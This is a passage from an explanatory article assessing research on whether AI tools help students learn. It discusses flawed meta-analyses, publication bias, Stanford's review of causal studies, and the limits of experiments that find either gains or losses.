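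He found impossible statistics, references to papers that did not exist, and studies that could not show whether AI improved learning. In one study, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. In another, students who chatted with a bot felt less anxious. Less anxiety may be a real benefit, but averaging it with exam scores doesn't measure learning.

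O'Neill concluded that none of the 14 provided a valid basis for its claims, according to NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, a post by Ben Williamson of the University of Edinburgh. Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis expert at Northwestern University, told Barshay that even the question was too broad. She compared it to asking whether math education is effective, which depends on the teaching method.

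The unanimous results may also reflect *publication bias*, in which studies with welcome results are more likely to appear in print. O'Neill found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. Such calls might discourage researchers from submitting studies that found no effect.

In an extreme case, publication bias can make a tool with no effect appear to have a large average benefit. Suppose many research teams each test such a tool on 25 students and compare them with 25 others. By chance, about one team in 40 will find a statistically significant gain. If journals publish only those results, the published gains will average about two thirds of an SD, close to the figure that Deng and colleagues reported. Real selection is unlikely to be this strict, but milder selection can still exaggerate a small benefit.

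In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, František Bartoš and his coauthors analyzed 1,840 results from 67 meta-analyses. After adjusting for publication bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.20 SD, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.32. They also estimated that the effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to +1.9 SD, so the average is almost useless to a school choosing a particular tool. They think it plausible that AI helps people learn, but say the evidence is too weak to support recommendations for schools.

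O'Neill's audit covers only 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and is a preprint that no journal has reviewed. The 39 also can't be every meta-analysis in the field, since the one by Maier and colleagues found no clear effect on learning. O'Neill is now conducting his own meta-analysis, and Barshay reports that its early results are far less encouraging than those of the audited papers.

Poor meta-analyses are also found in education research that isn't about AI. Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses* that researchers seldom used the best available methods in meta-analyses of education programs in general. Responding to Williamson, Downes similarly says that education researchers were mass-producing meta-analyses long before ChatGPT.

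### The Stanford review

The AI Hub for Education, a research group at Stanford University, took a more selective approach in a review published on November 10, 2026, discarding weak studies and describing the rest without averaging their results. By the end of June, the group's collection held 1,686 papers on AI relevant to schools. Only 52 passed its test for strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in its March review.

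Of the 868 papers that the group considered for the update, 201 were randomized trials or similar studies, and 32 passed the screening. An AI model did the first round, so it may have rejected some good papers before a person saw them. Most papers in the collection are preprints.

Walker, Fesler and colleagues conclude in their November review that AI is more likely to support learning when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work. Neither kind of use helps consistently. Explanations, guided practice and feedback from AI improved learning in some studies and made no difference in others, even compared with ordinary textbooks or practice websites.

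The review expresses less confidence than its predecessor in tools that withhold answers. In March, the AI Hub for Education said that AI tutors with teaching safeguards showed more promise than general chatbots. But in a newer experiment with 199 American college students, participants learned more when GPT-5 gave them the correct answer and an explanation right away than when it began with encouragement and hints. They were receiving feedback on tasks, so many may have tried the task before they saw the answer. Seeing the answer may help students after they have made an attempt, but harm their learning if it replaces the attempt.

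Several of the newer studies also show a gain in something easy to measure without a gain in learning. German student teachers enjoyed analyzing physics data with a chatbot more than with Excel, but learned about as much either way. Teaching assistants at an American university who received AI suggestions gave students nearly twice as much feedback. The students' revised work improved, but they did not do significantly better on a later test.

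In another study, American teachers received AI summaries of their students' progress. Their students started and completed more assignments, but average scores did not rise. If the summaries led struggling students to hand in work they would otherwise have skipped, those students' low scores could have pulled down the average and hidden an improvement among the other students.

The 52 papers contain little evidence about how AI affects schoolchildren over time. Most of the new ones study college students, and only five of those on AI tools for students took place in American schools. The follow-up tests that found lasting gains came between three days and a week after the lesson, and no study in the review shows whether gains persist longer.

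### A positive average and large losses

Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 randomized experiments, including their own. The average gain on tests taken without AI is 0.18 SD in the July 2026 version of their paper and 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29) in another version. This is better evidence of learning than Wang and Fan's average, but it still combines very different uses of AI.

The tools include GPT Base and GPT Tutor from the Turkish experiment, an early code-writing model called Codex, and Google's Gemini. The learners included children as young as ten who were new to Python, as well as medical and dental students. The shortest experiments lasted a single session, and the longest was eight weeks of lessons in Sierra Leone. Apart from their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes found only two experiments that checked whether the learning lasted, one after 24 hours and the other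 after a week.

The July average combines 26 results, some of which come from the same students. If the calculation treats those results as independent, the average is more uncertain than it appears.

The average can be accurate and still differ greatly from the effect of ordinary use. Suppose students who use AI for explanations gain 0.3 SD and students who copy lose 0.4 SD. In an experiment where 80% ask for explanations and 20% copy, the average effect is a gain of 0.16 SD. If the proportions are reversed at home, the same chatbot causes an average loss of 0.26 SD, although a school that relied on the experiment would expect a benefit.

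The difference grows if students at home use AI to finish early and if their losses build up over months, as seems to have happened in the Chinese school records.

The two kinds of study also count different people. Researchers running a trial usually include everyone who was offered the tool, even those who never opened it, which brings the average effect closer to zero. The Chinese figures cover only students who chose to use AI.

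The American ALEKS records also suggest a learning loss from ordinary use of ChatGPT. Walker and colleagues report that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practicing word problems and did worse on them, relative to graph problems, on supervised assessments. The lower scores make it less likely that students had simply become more efficient, though something else may have made word problems harder for them in those years.

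### Doubts about the studies of harm

Small studies can exaggerate losses in the same way they exaggerate gains. Shen and Tamkin had 26 programmers in each group, enough to detect a gap of about 0.55 SD or more. If the true loss were 0.3 SD, fewer than one in five experiments of that size would find a statistically significant loss, and each of those would overstate the true loss by at least 80%. So the loss of 0.74 SD in their experiment may well be an overestimate, even if AI did reduce what the programmers learned.

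Some of the studies of harm in the Stanford review are even smaller. One, on students who had ChatGPT write their code, had 24 participants. Walker and colleagues also cite Kosmyna's small experiment as evidence that students who had used a general chatbot did worse when they later worked without AI.

It's hard to tell which way publication bias affects this research. Journals that ask for papers on AI's benefits may discourage researchers from submitting evidence of harm. Reporters and readers may be more interested in a study that finds harm than in one that finds none, so the best-known studies of harm could be unusually alarming. Maier and colleagues found no sign of publication bias in the research on learning to program, but they had only 11 results to check, too few to rule it out.

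Researchers who expect harm, like those who expect benefits, choose their tasks, and that choice can decide the result. An experiment can fairly test one situation without showing how often students are in it.

Money also influences what gets studied. Williamson expects technology companies to become the main source of trusted evidence on AI in education because academic research has been so poor. He points to Google's trials of its tutors and to OpenAI's tools for measuring what students learn in study mode. A company's trial can be rigorous, but the company decides what to test and may have little reason to study students copying their homework.

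Researchers can reduce these problems by publicly registering their predictions before they collect data and publishing the results even if the predictions were wrong, as Fischer and colleagues did in Berlin.
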